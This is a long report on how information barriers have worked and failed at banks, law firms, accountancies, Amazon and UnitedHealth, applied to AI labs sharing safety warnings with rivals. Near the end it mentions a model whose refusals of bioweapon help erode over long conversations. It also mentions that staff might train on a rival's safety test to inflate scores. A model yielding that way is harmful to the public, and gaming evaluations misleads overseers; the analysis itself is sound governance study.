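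Even when firms kept records, the records were often incomplete. Some firms did not write down why the control room had decided that a piece of information was not important enough to put a company on the watch list. Online data rooms, where banks share deal documents, logged who opened each file, but firms did not always keep the logs after a deal closed, when an investigator would be most likely to want them. A lab would likewise need to keep its access logs after finishing the work that a rival's warning led to.

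The SEC also reported that some firms lacked controls for confidential information they received in less obvious ways, such as through a seat on a bankruptcy committee. That review did not cover Marathon because it was an investment adviser, but Marathon had much the same gap eight years later.

A Wells Fargo broker heard from a customer that a private equity firm planned to buy Burger King, and made $175,000 trading on the news. After the deal was announced, compliance staff reviewed the trade. They noted that the broker had bought shortly beforehand and worked in the same city as Burger King, but closed the matter. Wells Fargo also kept no records of reviews that found nothing wrong, so it could not prove they had taken place. It paid $5 million in 2014. No internal barrier would have stopped the customer from talking, as Barrack and colleagues point out, but a better review might have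 caught the broker.

### Hints that break no rule

Better records would not capture everything that passes between colleagues. Daniela Peluso, the anthropologist who wrote *Turning a blind eye*, spent six months between 2015 and 2017 among staff at several multinational banks in New York. She already had nearly twenty years' experience as an investment banker. At the firm she studied most closely, bankers and analysts worked in separate areas, and a compliance officer had to accompany anyone who crossed between them.

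Staff had nevertheless learned to communicate across the barrier without saying anything improper, which they called playing "the game". For example, a banker might want to manage a company's next share issue, and the chief executive might complain that the bank's analysts never write about the company. The banker must not ask an analyst to start, but can give the chief executive an analyst's phone number. When the company calls, the analyst can guess, without being told a secret, that the bank wants the company's business and that a favourable report would help.

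Colleagues who suspected something avoided finding out more. One banker told Peluso that they had never seen others do anything wrong but could guess what was going on. Peluso argues that breaches mostly go unchallenged until somebody loses money.

Peluso also writes that barriers "mostly work as they should". The study draws mainly on one firm and does not count how often people gave deniable hints, so it is evidence that such hints happen but not that they are common. At an AI lab, a safety researcher who had read a rival's warning could hint in the same way by suggesting that a product manager talk to a particular engineer and saying nothing else.

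### What caused the failures

These cases can't show how often barriers fail, because they include only the failures regulators detected and leave out the barriers that held. They probably include too few leaks of the kind Peluso describes, which leave no message or recording behind. The table therefore lists the causes regulators have found without ranking them by how common they are.

| Cause | Example | Would tighter access limits have prevented it? |
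|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Morgan Stanley's desk won business by tipping off hedge funds | No, because the desk needed to know about the sales |
| Access | Virtu's traders could allegedly open customers' records with a shared password | Yes, because the traders had no need to see the records |
| Seniority | McKinsey partners advised companies and oversaw funds that invested in them | Only if the partners had given up one of the two roles |
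| Informal talk | Goldman's analysts discussed companies with traders just before changing their ratings | Only if Goldman had stopped meetings that it wanted to hold |
| Missing logs | Wells Fargo kept no record of reviews that found nothing wrong | No, but better records would have exposed weak reviews sooner |

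## When do courts trust a wall inside a law firm?

Regulators usually examine a bank's barrier after something has gone wrong, but judges often have to decide whether a law firm's barrier will hold before there is any evidence of a leak. An AI lab considering whether to warn a rival has to make the same kind of decision.

Suppose a lawyer spends a year defending a drug company, learns which studies worry the company most, and then joins the firm that is suing it. The lawyer can't work on the lawsuit. Courts also start by presuming that the lawyer's knowledge will spread to new colleagues, so they may bar the whole firm from the case. The same problem can arise when a firm takes on a client with a claim against a company the firm once advised. To keep the work, a firm can try to put a screen, the legal profession's version of an information barrier, around the lawyers who know the secrets.

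### KPMG and the prince

The leading English case, *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (Browne-Wilkinson, Hope and colleagues, 1998), concerned accountants who were doing much of a lawyer's job. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a barrier that looked thorough.

Between 1996 and 1998 KPMG helped Prince Jefri, the youngest brother of the Sultan of Brunei, with a major lawsuit. Its forensic accountants, who investigate finances for use in court, interviewed witnesses and prepared ideas for cross-examination. They learned what the prince owned, where it was, and which companies held it for him. In all, 168 KPMG staff worked for him, and the firm earned about £4.6 million.

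That work ended in May 1998. In early July the Brunei Investment Agency, which the prince had chaired and KPMG audited, asked the firm to find out where large sums from its funds had gone. The investigation was likely to lead to the prince's assets. KPMG decided that it had no conflict of interest because he was no longer a client, and it didn't tell him about the new job.

KPMG did build a barrier. The partner in charge had never received the prince's secrets. About 50 people worked on the new project. Of these, 11 had worked for the prince before, and KPMG said none of the 11 knew anything confidential. Most of the work took place in Brunei, and the London team had a restricted room in a different building from the forensic department. KPMG deleted its electronic records of the earlier job and left the papers with its solicitors. The solicitors contacted 146 people who had worked for the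 prince, and all confirmed they had not discussed confidential matters outside the team. Another 23 had left the firm and could not be traced.

Lord Millett, who gave the main judgment, held that a former client need only show that the firm holds relevant confidential information and is acting for someone with opposing interests. The firm must then show that there is no real risk of the information reaching the people acting for that other client. Even a small risk is enough to stop the firm from acting, if it is more than fanciful. The starting point is that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm", a passage Laddie (1999) quotes in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood*.

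Lord Millett borrowed a Canadian test of whether a firm had taken "all reasonable measures" to prevent disclosure, and replaced "all reasonable" with "effective". An English law firm can therefore lose the client even if it has done everything reasonable. KPMG had asked the court to weigh a low risk of disclosure against its own interests and those of the new client, but the court refused. American brokerages have an easier standard to meet, since the 1988 Act requires procedures "reasonably designed" to prevent misuse, and a brokerage can satisfy that rule even if information leaks.

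The barrier failed largely because it separated people who were used to working together in the same department. KPMG had put it up for one job, and both teams were large, with staff coming from other projects and going back to them. Lord Millett thought an effective barrier should be "an established part of the organisational structure of the firm" and should not depend on sworn statements from the staff involved. KPMG's barrier failed even though the judges called the firm "very experienced" in running barriers, according to CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999).

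Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) reported that the judgment called for physical separation between departments, including where staff ate. A City lawyer told the magazine that this would be very difficult within one department. An AI lab whose researchers move between safety work and model training would have the same difficulty.

### Three more firms

Three months later, Mr Justice Laddie took a more flexible view of barriers put up late. The accountancy firm Robson Rhodes had been helping 659 investors in a Lloyd's insurance syndicate to sue the syndicate's auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster (PKF). Then it announced a merger with PKF. One of the investors feared that the accountants could reveal details of the case to their new partners through "even an innocent answer, or a silence".

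The judge, Laddie, said the crucial question was "will the barriers work?", and that it did not matter whether the firm had built them before or after the problem arose. Robson Rhodes argued that only four accountants and perhaps a couple of secretaries knew the secrets, and that one of the four had already left. The judge replied that small numbers might reduce the risk but did not make it fanciful, and that the firm's proposed safeguards did not go far enough. He let the merger go ahead on condition that the firm also kept people physically apart. The three remaining accountants could not share premises or have any professional contact with anyone at PKF connected with the audits or the lawsuits until the cases ended, which he expected to take about 12 to 18 months. The investors could also send an independent auditor to check that the firm had deleted its files.

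The judge did not forbid the two groups to meet socially, because he thought the chance of a leak at a party was fanciful once they no longer worked together. Peluso's account of how bankers pass hints suggests that this was optimistic.

The law firm White & Case acted too late. In 2010 it advised a Ukrainian businessman, Victor Pinchuk, in a dispute with two partners in a joint venture. In 2011 a different team at the firm began restructuring companies that those two partners owned, and learned what assets the companies had and where. A conflict check had flagged the earlier dispute, but Pinchuk's lawyers at the firm mistakenly believed that he had settled it. In May 2012 they resumed work on the dispute, and part of their job was to identify the partners' assets.

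White & Case put screens in place only in March 2013 and did not tell the companies, according to Clifford Chance's *Risk of confidential information misuse bars firm from acting further* (2014). McNair Chambers' *English High Court Injuncts International Law Firm* places one team in New York and the other in London and Moscow, but that distance had not been enough to protect the companies. The firm investigated and found that nobody on Pinchuk's team had opened the restructuring files, and the people it could interview denied having discussed them. The judge said people could have talked without opening a file, or let something slip without noticing. The firm also had no statements from the restructuring team or from staff who had left. In January 2014 the judge barred the firm from acting for Pinchuk in the case, and treated the harm to Pinchuk as irrelevant.

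The London firm Simmons & Simmons did better in court in 2022. It had done minor regulatory work for a new bank, the Bank of London, while its trademark lawyers were preparing a claim against the bank over its name. A partner had overlooked the conflict report in his inbox. When he found out about the claim on 9 August, he asked the IT department to lock the file, and from the next morning only he could open it. Isaacs (2022) found that the firm had set up an effective barrier as soon as practicable and that there was no real risk of a leak (*The Bank of London Group Limited v Simmons & Simmons LLP*).

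Simmons & Simmons had also gone months without a barrier. Its trademark lawyers had been working on their case since December, and the regulatory work began the following March. Both firms relied heavily on their lawyers' word that nobody had talked, but Simmons & Simmons had statements from lawyers on both sides of the wall, and the bank didn't challenge their honesty. Less was also at stake, because the firm had charged the bank £5,435 and the judge was not persuaded that the secrets had anything to do with the trademark claim. The case shows that a quick response helps, but it is a poor guide to what a court would accept if the secrets were valuable to the other side.

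The strict test protects former clients, so Clifford Chance's *Contentious Commentary* (2014) may overstate the reach of the White & Case judge's remarks when it warns that they might make barriers impractical in other businesses. In 2020 the Court of Appeal considered a law firm that had acted against a glassware company in one case, settled it, and then acted for another of the company's opponents. The firm owed the company no duty of loyalty, so the company had to prove that the barrier did not work (Legal Futures, *Court of Appeal upholds law firm's Chinese wall*). An AI lab that sends a warning to a competitor is closer to the glassware company than to the prince, unless their agreement puts the burden of proof on the recipient.

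### What American firms have to do

American rules depend more on how the conflict arose than on whether a particular wall works. The American Bar Association publishes model rules that each state can adopt or change. Under *Rule 1.10* (2023), a firm can use a wall without the former client's consent if the conflict comes from a lawyer's time at a previous firm. The new firm must keep the lawyer out of the matter from early on and give them no part of the fee from it. Withholding the fee removes one motive to leak, though the lawyer still benefits if the firm does well.

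The firm must also write promptly to the former client to describe the screen and state that it is complying with the rules. The letter must say that a court or tribunal may be able to review the arrangement, and the firm must agree to answer questions and objections promptly. If the former client asks in writing, the screened lawyer and a partner must both certify their compliance at reasonable intervals and again when the screen ends. North Carolina State Bar's *Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* advises firms to send the notice as soon as practicable after they realize they need a screen. White & Case would have failed the notice requirement because it told the companies nothing.

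The exception does not cover people who already work together. Under Opinion 18-02, which the Illinois State Bar Association's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* summarises, a firm can't use screening to protect its existing members from each other's conflicts. Under that approach, KPMG could not have relied on any barrier, however good, without the prince's consent. This matters for AI labs because a researcher who receives a rival's warning usually already works with the people who would benefit from it. A new recruit from the rival would be more like the lawyer whom the rule allows a firm to screen.

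States disagree even about newcomers. When the American Bar Association was debating the change in 2009, 12 states already allowed screening as fully as the proposal did, according to its *Materials on House Report 109*. Legal Ethics Texas' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* now includes much the same exception for screened newcomers. The main paragraph of the Kansas Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* makes an exception for a lawyer's personal interests but none for a screened newcomer. The same is true of the New Hampshire Judicial Branch's *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest*. Florida's *Rule 4-1.10 — Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* also starts from a ban. California allows a firm to screen a newcomer only if that lawyer did not substantially participate in the earlier matter.

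### Nobody has counted the leaks

There seems to be no data on law firms comparable to the German or Israeli trading data. The best-known fieldwork is Susan Shapiro's book *Tangled Loyalties* (2002), for which she interviewed lawyers at 128 firms in Illinois about conflicts of interest. Interviews can show how firms find conflicts and what they do about them, but lawyers can't report leaks they never noticed, and they have good reason not to report the ones they did notice.

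Court decisions don't show how often these barriers work. Brick Court Chambers' *No conflict of interest for City law firm* (2022) says there have been few reported cases about solicitors' conflicts since the KPMG judgment, and that solicitors have won even fewer. The chambers was announcing a win by one of its own barristers, so it had some reason to stress how rare such wins are. Humphreys' *Chinese walls* describes three decisions from 1999, and the court accepted the barrier in two of them. Both sources cover only how often judges were satisfied in cases that reached court. A firm with a hopeless barrier may drop the client before anyone sues, and a former client who trusts the firm may never object.

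Researchers would probably struggle to measure these leaks. A trade has a date and a price, but a lawyer who has heard an opponent's secret may use it only to ask a witness a better question. Courts have adopted a strict rule partly because they can't check whether a wall has worked. In the KPMG case, Lord Hope said one reason for judges to act early is that it may be very difficult to prove afterwards how information got out, who received it, and what harm it did.

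### Trying not to use what you know

No court in these cases let a lawyer who knew one side's secrets work for the other side on a promise to ignore them. KPMG offered to promise not to use or disclose what it had learned about the prince, but the House of Lords still stopped the work. The Frontier Model Forum's list of permitted uses depends on much the same promise whenever the person who reads a rival's warning also trains models.

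Judges themselves sometimes have to disregard information they have seen, as when a judge rules evidence inadmissible and then decides the case without a jury. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested how well American judges do this. They gave judges cases to decide and compared those who had seen the inadmissible evidence with those who had not. If the judges could disregard it, the two groups should have reached similar decisions.

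The judges often failed to disregard inadmissible information, even when they had been reminded that it was inadmissible or had excluded it themselves. They had trouble ignoring the amount that one side had demanded in settlement talks, a conversation protected by lawyer-client privilege, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing.

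The judges succeeded in disregarding what they had learned in two situations. In one, the police had obtained a statement by violating a suspect's right to a lawyer. According to *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), 17.7% of judges who had not heard the statement convicted the defendant, compared with 20.7% of those who had heard it and the argument for suppressing it, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other, judges had to decide whether the police had good enough grounds for a search, and knowing what the search had found did not sway them.

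Judges may have managed better in these two situations because the law gave them a narrow question. Whether the police had grounds to search depends on what they knew beforehand, so a judge can decide from those facts and set aside what the search found. Choosing a research project is more like setting damages, because a research director weighs many considerations together and has no rule for which to ignore.

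Jurors also have trouble ignoring what they have heard. A 2006 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues pooled 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes its finding that inadmissible evidence had a small but robust effect on verdicts even after a judge had told jurors to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason for it, so a lab could at least tell its researchers why a rival's information is off limits.

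The problem is probably worse at a lab than in these experiments. The judges had no stake in the outcome, were trained to exclude evidence, and knew which fact to ignore. A research director would want the project to succeed and might have forgotten that an idea came from a rival.

### When knowing a secret is enough to stop someone working

American employers have used the same argument about memory to keep former staff away from competitors. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1995. William Redmond ran PepsiCo's drinks business in California and knew its pricing and marketing plans for the following year. He left for Quaker, which competed with PepsiCo through Gatorade and Snapple. He had not signed an agreement barring him from joining a competitor, and PepsiCo did not accuse him of taking documents. He had also promised Quaker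 not to disclose other companies' secrets.

The court thought the promise was not enough. It said that unless Redmond had "an uncanny ability to compartmentalize information", he would rely on what he knew about PepsiCo when he made decisions for Quaker. It upheld an order that kept him out of the job for about five months, partly because he had not been candid with PepsiCo about leaving. Under this reasoning, called the inevitable disclosure doctrine, a court can stop someone from taking a job they could not do without using a former employer's secrets, even if they intend to be honest.

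California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock Co.* (2002), a state appeals court considered the case of a sales executive who had moved from one lock maker to another. It held that the doctrine would in effect impose a non-compete agreement the employee had never signed. California generally refuses to enforce such agreements even when employees do sign them. An employer there can still sue over actual or threatened misuse of a trade secret, but it must show more than that a former employee knows the secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 similarly bars courts from restricting someone's employment merely because of what they know.

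The court in *Whyte* accepted the risk that employees would use a former employer's secrets because it valued their freedom to change jobs, not because it found that people are good at ignoring secrets. A law firm's former client doesn't have to accept that risk, because the firm can usually turn down the new work and the would-be client can hire someone else.

Many leading AI labs are in California, and researchers often move between them. A lab there generally can't stop a researcher from joining a competitor just because they have read a third company's warning. The company that sent the warning also can't expect a California court to infer misuse just because someone who read it now works on a similar model. It would need evidence of what that person did with the information.

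## What happened when firms received secrets for one purpose and could profit from another?

Investigators have occasionally found such evidence. In the mid-2010s, PwC partners in Australia used confidential government information to sell tax advice, and KPMG partners in the United States used such information to pass inspections. Partners at both firms left emails describing what they were doing. The information had nothing to do with share prices, so trading records could not have exposed them. These uses are closer than those in the bank cases to what a lab might do with a rival's safety report.

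### PwC and the tax rules

In 2013 the Australian Treasury was preparing rules to stop multinational companies from using artificial structures to avoid tax. It confidentially consulted practitioners, including Peter Collins, who led PwC Australia's international tax work. Collins signed a confidentiality agreement on 11 December 2013 and two more in April 2016 and February 2018, according to the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023).

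Collins passed what he learned to colleagues in Australia and overseas, and some of them passed it on to clients and potential clients. The main new law took effect on 1 January 2016. PwC sold companies ways around it under the name Project North America, and the first round of this work earned at least A$2.5 million. The schemes put about A$180 million a year of tax at risk. Collins's conflict came from his job advising companies on tax, and in 2016 he won the Tax Institute of Australia's award for corporate tax adviser of the year, according to The Irish Times' *Former PwC partner banned for two years in Australia for leaking information* (2023).

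PwC eventually gave the senators the names of 63 current or former partners and staff who had received at least one email containing the information. It argued that many of them had done nothing wrong, because the email went to two large distribution groups and did not look like a breach of confidence. That may well be true, since once Collins had taken the information out of its original context, colleagues had no way to tell that they should ignore it. A researcher who gets a useful suggestion from a lab's safety staff would have the same problem.

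The main control on the information was Collins's own promise. The Tax Practitioners Board, which regulates tax agents, found that PwC lacked adequate arrangements for managing the conflict between advising the government and advising companies. Internal messages indicated that Collins knew the firm would use the information to win new clients.

The leak came out because the tax office was investigating companies' efforts to avoid the new law. It had noticed these efforts by April 2016, and later that year it demanded documents from the four largest accounting firms. PwC withheld many of its documents by claiming legal professional privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. The tax office found the first hints of a leak at the end of 2017. Secrecy rules allowed it to share only general concerns with the Treasury, and in February 2018 Collins signed his third agreement with the Treasury.

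Police looked at some of the documents and concluded after about a year that they did not have enough evidence for a formal investigation. The tax office referred Collins to the Board in July 2020, and the Board published its reasons in January 2023, seven years after the law took effect. That May, senators published 144 pages of redacted PwC emails, and the Treasury asked the police to consider a criminal investigation. The senators concluded that PwC had tried for years to cover up the breach. They found no evidence that any colleague or leader had objected to it before it became public.

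The Board barred Collins from registering as a tax agent for two years, and the corporate regulator later banned him from providing financial services for eight (Ravlic, 2024, *A year after the PwC scandal broke, what have we learned?*). Tom Seymour, who had run PwC's tax business and then the whole Australian firm, resigned as chief executive in May 2023 after confirming that he had received some of the emails. In September 2025, the Tax Practitioners Board (2025) cancelled his registration and barred him from reapplying for four years. It found he had been told that people who reported to him would take part in the confidential consultations. The Board finished its last four cases the following month (Ravlic, 2025). It had also ordered PwC to train staff, improve its handling of conflicts and report on its progress every six months.

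### KPMG's "ethical divider"

KPMG Australia had a barrier, but information still got through it. In June 2026 its chairman told a parliamentary hearing that unredacted information about the telecoms company Optus had moved "through an ethical divider" to a team bidding to audit Optus's rival Telstra. Telstra chose Deloitte instead. A whistleblower had also alleged that KPMG used confidential board papers from Lendlease, a property company it audited, to support bids for two other large audits, according to Claims Journal's *KPMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026).

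KPMG had said that internal and external investigations had not substantiated the whistleblower's claims. The evidence about Optus emerged only when the law firm Allens investigated. KPMG also waited a year to tell Lendlease about the complaint, and KPMG's former chief executive said he had not told Optus about it. A lab that sends a warning to a rival should therefore be wary if the rival says it looked for a leak and found nothing, and should not assume that the rival would report a suspected leak.

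The damage to KPMG has been severe. Lendlease decided to end its nearly seventy-year relationship with the firm, and the bank ANZ ended one of 57 years (Colliander, *KPMG:s globala chefsjurist lämnar*, 2026). The corporate regulator opened a formal investigation into three partners (Tuoi Tre News, *KPMG Australia faces probe by corporate regulator*, 2026). In July the firm stopped taking new state government work and sacked a partner (Accounting Today, *KPMG stops new Australia state government work, sacks partner*, 2026).

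Senators also questioned a former partner who had photographed confidential documents (Santhebennur, 2026, *How the KPMG inquiry tested surprising photo evidence*). A download log would not record a photograph. In a separate breach, KPMG moved sensitive material belonging to Australia's largest federal agency outside its secure environment, and officials considered firing the firm, according to The Star's *Australian agency mulled firing KPMG over data-handling rule breach, documents show* (2026).

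### The inspection lists

KPMG's American firm had misused a different kind of secret a decade earlier. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects some of each large firm's audits and keeps its selection secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, the board found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits. KPMG set out to improve and in 2015 hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the team inspecting its audits.

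Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied the list of KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year and the criteria it had used to choose them. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), David Middendorf, a senior partner, asked over lunch on Sweet's first day at KPMG whether a particular bank was on the list. Sweet testified that Middendorf told him the next day to be loyal to KPMG alone. Within about a week, Sweet had handed over the list.

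KPMG had already locked nearly all the files when that list arrived, so it was too late to change the paperwork. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspector angry about missing a promotion, phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of thirteen clients on the next list. This time KPMG could still make changes, because auditors at the time had 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling their files. Within that period, Sweet and others reviewed the files of seven banks on the list and suggested changes. A partner hid the purpose by telling audit teams that the reviews were routine work on all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

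The PCAOB's inspectors had often criticised how KPMG checked banks' general allowances for bad loans. In 2016 they made no such criticisms, and they gave special praise to two of the audits that Sweet had reviewed. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks that the firm had not been warned about, and found deficiencies in how it had audited loan allowances at six of them. Ten is a small sample, but few cases show so directly how much a firm gained from a secret.

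The people who misused the lists worked in the group responsible for the quality of KPMG's audits. A barrier between them and the sales staff would not have stopped them, because they wanted to look good to the regulator. Similarly, a lab's safety staff might train its model on the questions in a safety test shared by a rival and get a better score without making the model much safer. Sweet also helped KPMG's sales effort by sending the PCAOB's confidential comments on another firm's audit of a Spanish bank to a partner who was trying to win a different Spanish bank as a client.

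In February 2017 Wada supplied a list of 47 planned inspections. Sweet warned one of the partners whose audits were on it, and the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which informed the PCAOB roughly 21 months after Sweet had first handed over a list.

KPMG admitted the facts about its misuse of PCAOB data and paid $50 million in 2019, a penalty that also covered cheating on internal training exams (SEC, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data*, 2019). The firm now locks its files within two business days of issuing a report, so anyone who obtains a list of planned inspections has little time to exploit it. The PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the people involved.

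A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of fraud in 2019 on the theory that the lists were the PCAOB's property. The criminal cases collapsed after a federal appeals court ruled in December 2022 that such information was not property. That ruling came in a separate case, about a consultant who passed a health agency's plans to hedge funds. A dissenting judge warned that insiders might now sell government secrets to the highest bidder, according to the Associated Press' *Divided appeals court rejects 4 insider trading convictions* (2022).

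The law firm King & Spalding explains that prosecutors then conceded they had not proved the inspection lists were property, and in December 2023 the appeals court sent the KPMG case back for dismissal. The trial judge also threw out the convictions of Sweet and three other former KPMG staff, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*. None of this casts doubt on what KPMG admitted. These outcomes may not help someone who misuses a lab's secrets, because American courts have long treated a company's confidential business information as property.

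### Sellers' data at Amazon

Amazon runs an online marketplace where it sells its own goods in competition with independent sellers. It can see what each of them sells, so it could let them take the risk of testing new products and then copy the successful ones. In 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that, according to former employees, staff developing Amazon's own-brand products had used sellers' data in this way despite a company policy against it.

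The European Commission opened a formal investigation into Amazon in July 2019 and set out preliminary objections in November 2020, according to its *Antitrust* (2022). The law firm Willkie wrote in *European Commission accepts Amazon's commitments, ending competition concerns* (2022) that the Commission was concerned about Amazon's use of private seller data to calculate retail decisions. Software can make such calculations without any employee looking at a seller's records, so a rule about what staff may read would not be enough.

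On 20 December 2022 the European Commission made a set of promises by Amazon legally binding. One was to stop using private data about independent sellers to favour its own products, according to BEUC's *Commission antitrust decision obliges Amazon to give consumers more choice* (2022). The promise covers totals as well as data on individual sellers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Amazon commitments addressing allegation of non-public data usage by EU Commission*. A total can reveal one seller's figures if that seller accounts for nearly all the sales of a product. An anonymous summary of labs' warnings would similarly reveal which lab gave a warning if everyone knew that only one lab had a model capable of what it described.

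The Commission accepted these promises without deciding whether Amazon had broken the law, so the case can't show how much data Amazon's retail staff used or how much they gained. Amazon still needs the data to run the marketplace, so the remedy depends on restricting how the company uses it.

### Why a judge trusted UnitedHealth

An American judge took a much more favourable view of an information barrier in September 2022. UnitedHealth Group owns UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest commercial health insurer, and Optum, which sells software and data services to rival insurers. In 2021 UnitedHealth agreed to pay about $13 billion for Change Healthcare, whose network carries claims between doctors and insurers. Just over half of all commercial medical claims passed through the network, and Change had the right to use about half of those for other purposes. Processed claims can reveal an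 insurer's negotiated discounts and its rules for accepting or rejecting claims.

The Justice Department sued to stop the purchase, partly because it expected Optum to share rivals' secrets with UnitedHealthcare. Judge Carl Nichols disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2022). He accepted that the data had competitive value and that UnitedHealth had some incentive to exploit it. But he found that misusing it would put at risk all of Optum's business with outside customers, which had brought in about $63 billion the previous year.

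Nichols also relied on the company's existing controls. UnitedHealth's policy against sharing such information between its businesses dated from 2007, and in May 2022 the company added a specific policy for Optum and Change. Staff could see outside customers' sensitive information only if their jobs required it, and staff at competing businesses could not access the places where it was stored. Customers' contracts generally required Optum to protect their data and typically let them audit how it did so. Optum already held similar data from rival insurers, and the government could not point to a single leak. No rival insurer testified against the barrier.

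The government's economist argued that customers were unlikely to leave because they would never find out about any misuse. Nichols dismissed this as speculation, but it fairly describes what happened elsewhere. When the Treasury signed Collins up again, it did not know he had shared its plans, and KPMG's chief executive did not tell Optus about the whistleblower's complaint.

The evidence that UnitedHealth's barrier had never failed was also weaker than it sounds, because much of what Nichols cited was testimony from executives that they did not know of any breach. In April 2015 Seymour, appearing with Collins before a Senate committee, said he had "the utmost faith in the ethical standards" of PwC's staff.

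ProPublica later drew attention to documents from the case that make the ruling look more generous to UnitedHealth. In January 2020 the consultancy McKinsey advised UnitedHealth that it could use Change's claims data to "optimize benefit design" at UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealth's deal team made a similar point to the chief executive that April, and an internal document noted that some uses of the data could raise antitrust concerns. Nichols had considered the government's documents and thought they did not reveal a plan to spy on rivals. ProPublica also recalled a 2008 investigation by New York's attorney general, which the trial had not explored. The investigation found that Optum's data business, then called Ingenix, had let insurers manipulate a database used to set payments to patients, and that UnitedHealth had taken part. This is relevant to executives' testimony about the company's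 culture, although it did not involve a leak through a barrier.

UnitedHealth completed the purchase two weeks after the ruling. The Justice Department appealed but later dropped the case. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change's systems and stole the data of more than 100 million people. The theft showed that Change's defences against outsiders were weak, but it is not evidence that Optum gave rivals' data to UnitedHealthcare.

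A more general weakness in Nichols's reasoning about incentives is that a company's incentives can differ from those of its staff. PwC and KPMG also depended on clients' trust and had a great deal to lose. But a partner who wins a client gets much of the credit, while the whole firm suffers if the leak comes out years later. His reasoning is more convincing for the kind of misuse that the government feared at UnitedHealth, because getting useful insights from millions of claims would probably take a team of analysts and a decision by management. A researcher at an AI lab could pass on the useful part of a rival's warning in one sentence.

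### How misuse came to light

| Case | Main control | What exposed the misuse | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC Australia | One partner's signed promises | A tax office inquiry into avoidance schemes | About two years from the start of the law to the first hints, and seven to publication |
| KPMG Australia | An "ethical divider" | A whistleblower, then a law firm's investigation | About two years from the first complaint to the admission about Optus |
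| KPMG in the United States | The regulator's secrecy rules | A partner's suspicion | About 21 months |
| Amazon | A company policy | Alleged by former employees and the European Commission, but not established | About three and a half years from formal investigation to binding promises |
| UnitedHealth | Policies, separate storage, contracts and audits | No misuse shown | Not applicable |

In the three cases where a firm admitted misuse or a regulator established it, the firm's routine monitoring did not catch it. KPMG's American partner realised that something was wrong after one odd conversation. Firms that stop a leak early have little reason to announce it, which may partly explain this pattern, but the cases still suggest that a lab should make it easy for staff to report suspicions and should not rely only on access logs.

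### Where a lab is different

A lab's safety researcher is in much the same position as Collins. The Treasury wanted advice from someone who understood international tax, and the same expertise made the Treasury's plans valuable to PwC. To fix the flaws that rivals report, a lab likewise relies on the people who train its models.

Misuse would be harder to prove at an AI lab than in these cases. Collins had no permission to share the Treasury's plans with colleagues, and KPMG had no legitimate use for a stolen inspection list, so an email about using either was strong evidence of wrongdoing. But a researcher who writes, "Their model has this flaw, so we should change how we train ours," may be doing what the sender wanted. An investigator would have to show that a later decision went beyond fixing the flaw.

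PwC's schemes were also bound to attract attention eventually, because its clients dealt with a tax office that was looking for ways companies avoided the new law. But a lab that released a better model after reading a rival's warning would look like any other lab with a better model. The tax office could also demand PwC's emails, though it still took years to get the important ones.

The financial deterrent is probably weaker for a lab than it was for UnitedHealth, because the rivals who send warnings are not paying customers whose business the lab could lose. Suppose Optum made a 10% profit on its $63 billion of outside revenue, or $6.3 billion a year. Misusing a secret worth $500 million would then lose money on average unless the chance of being caught, and losing that business for a year, was below about 8%. Now suppose misusing a rival's warning would save a lab $300 million in research,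 and being caught would lose it future warnings it values at $100 million. On those figures alone, misuse would pay even if the lab were certain to be caught, though lawsuits, angry customers and staff resignations would add to its losses.

Labs have one advantage over Amazon's sellers, many of whom could not easily leave the marketplace. Labs both send and receive warnings, so a lab that suspects a rival of misusing its warnings can stop sending them. That threat works only if the sender finds out about the misuse. Carrying it out may also leave people who use the rival's models exposed to dangerous flaws, whereas the Treasury could have stopped consulting PwC and asked other tax experts.

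## Where would the wall run inside an AI lab?

A lab that receives a rival's warning first has to decide who may read it, and no lab has published its procedure for doing so. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest, by outlining how the company handles incidents. OpenAI may learn of a problem from automated monitoring, an employee, a customer, a regulator or the press. Staff decide how serious it is and notify the teams concerned. A response team looks for the cause and limits the damage, and OpenAI later makes a longer-term fix. A rival's warning would probably be handled in much the same way, although it may arrive before the flaw has harmed anyone.

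### From the inbox to the fix

Suppose Lab A finds that its model refuses to help with biological weapons at the start of a conversation but often gives in after several hours. Lab A then warns Lab B.

Lab B's lawyers would probably see the warning first. According to Just Security, antitrust law is too unclear for labs' in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly. The warning would then go to red-teamers, who attack their own company's models to find weaknesses. They need to know what Lab A did and have access to Lab B's models, but they don't have to tell anyone who works on products. Up to this point, a strict access restriction would do little harm.

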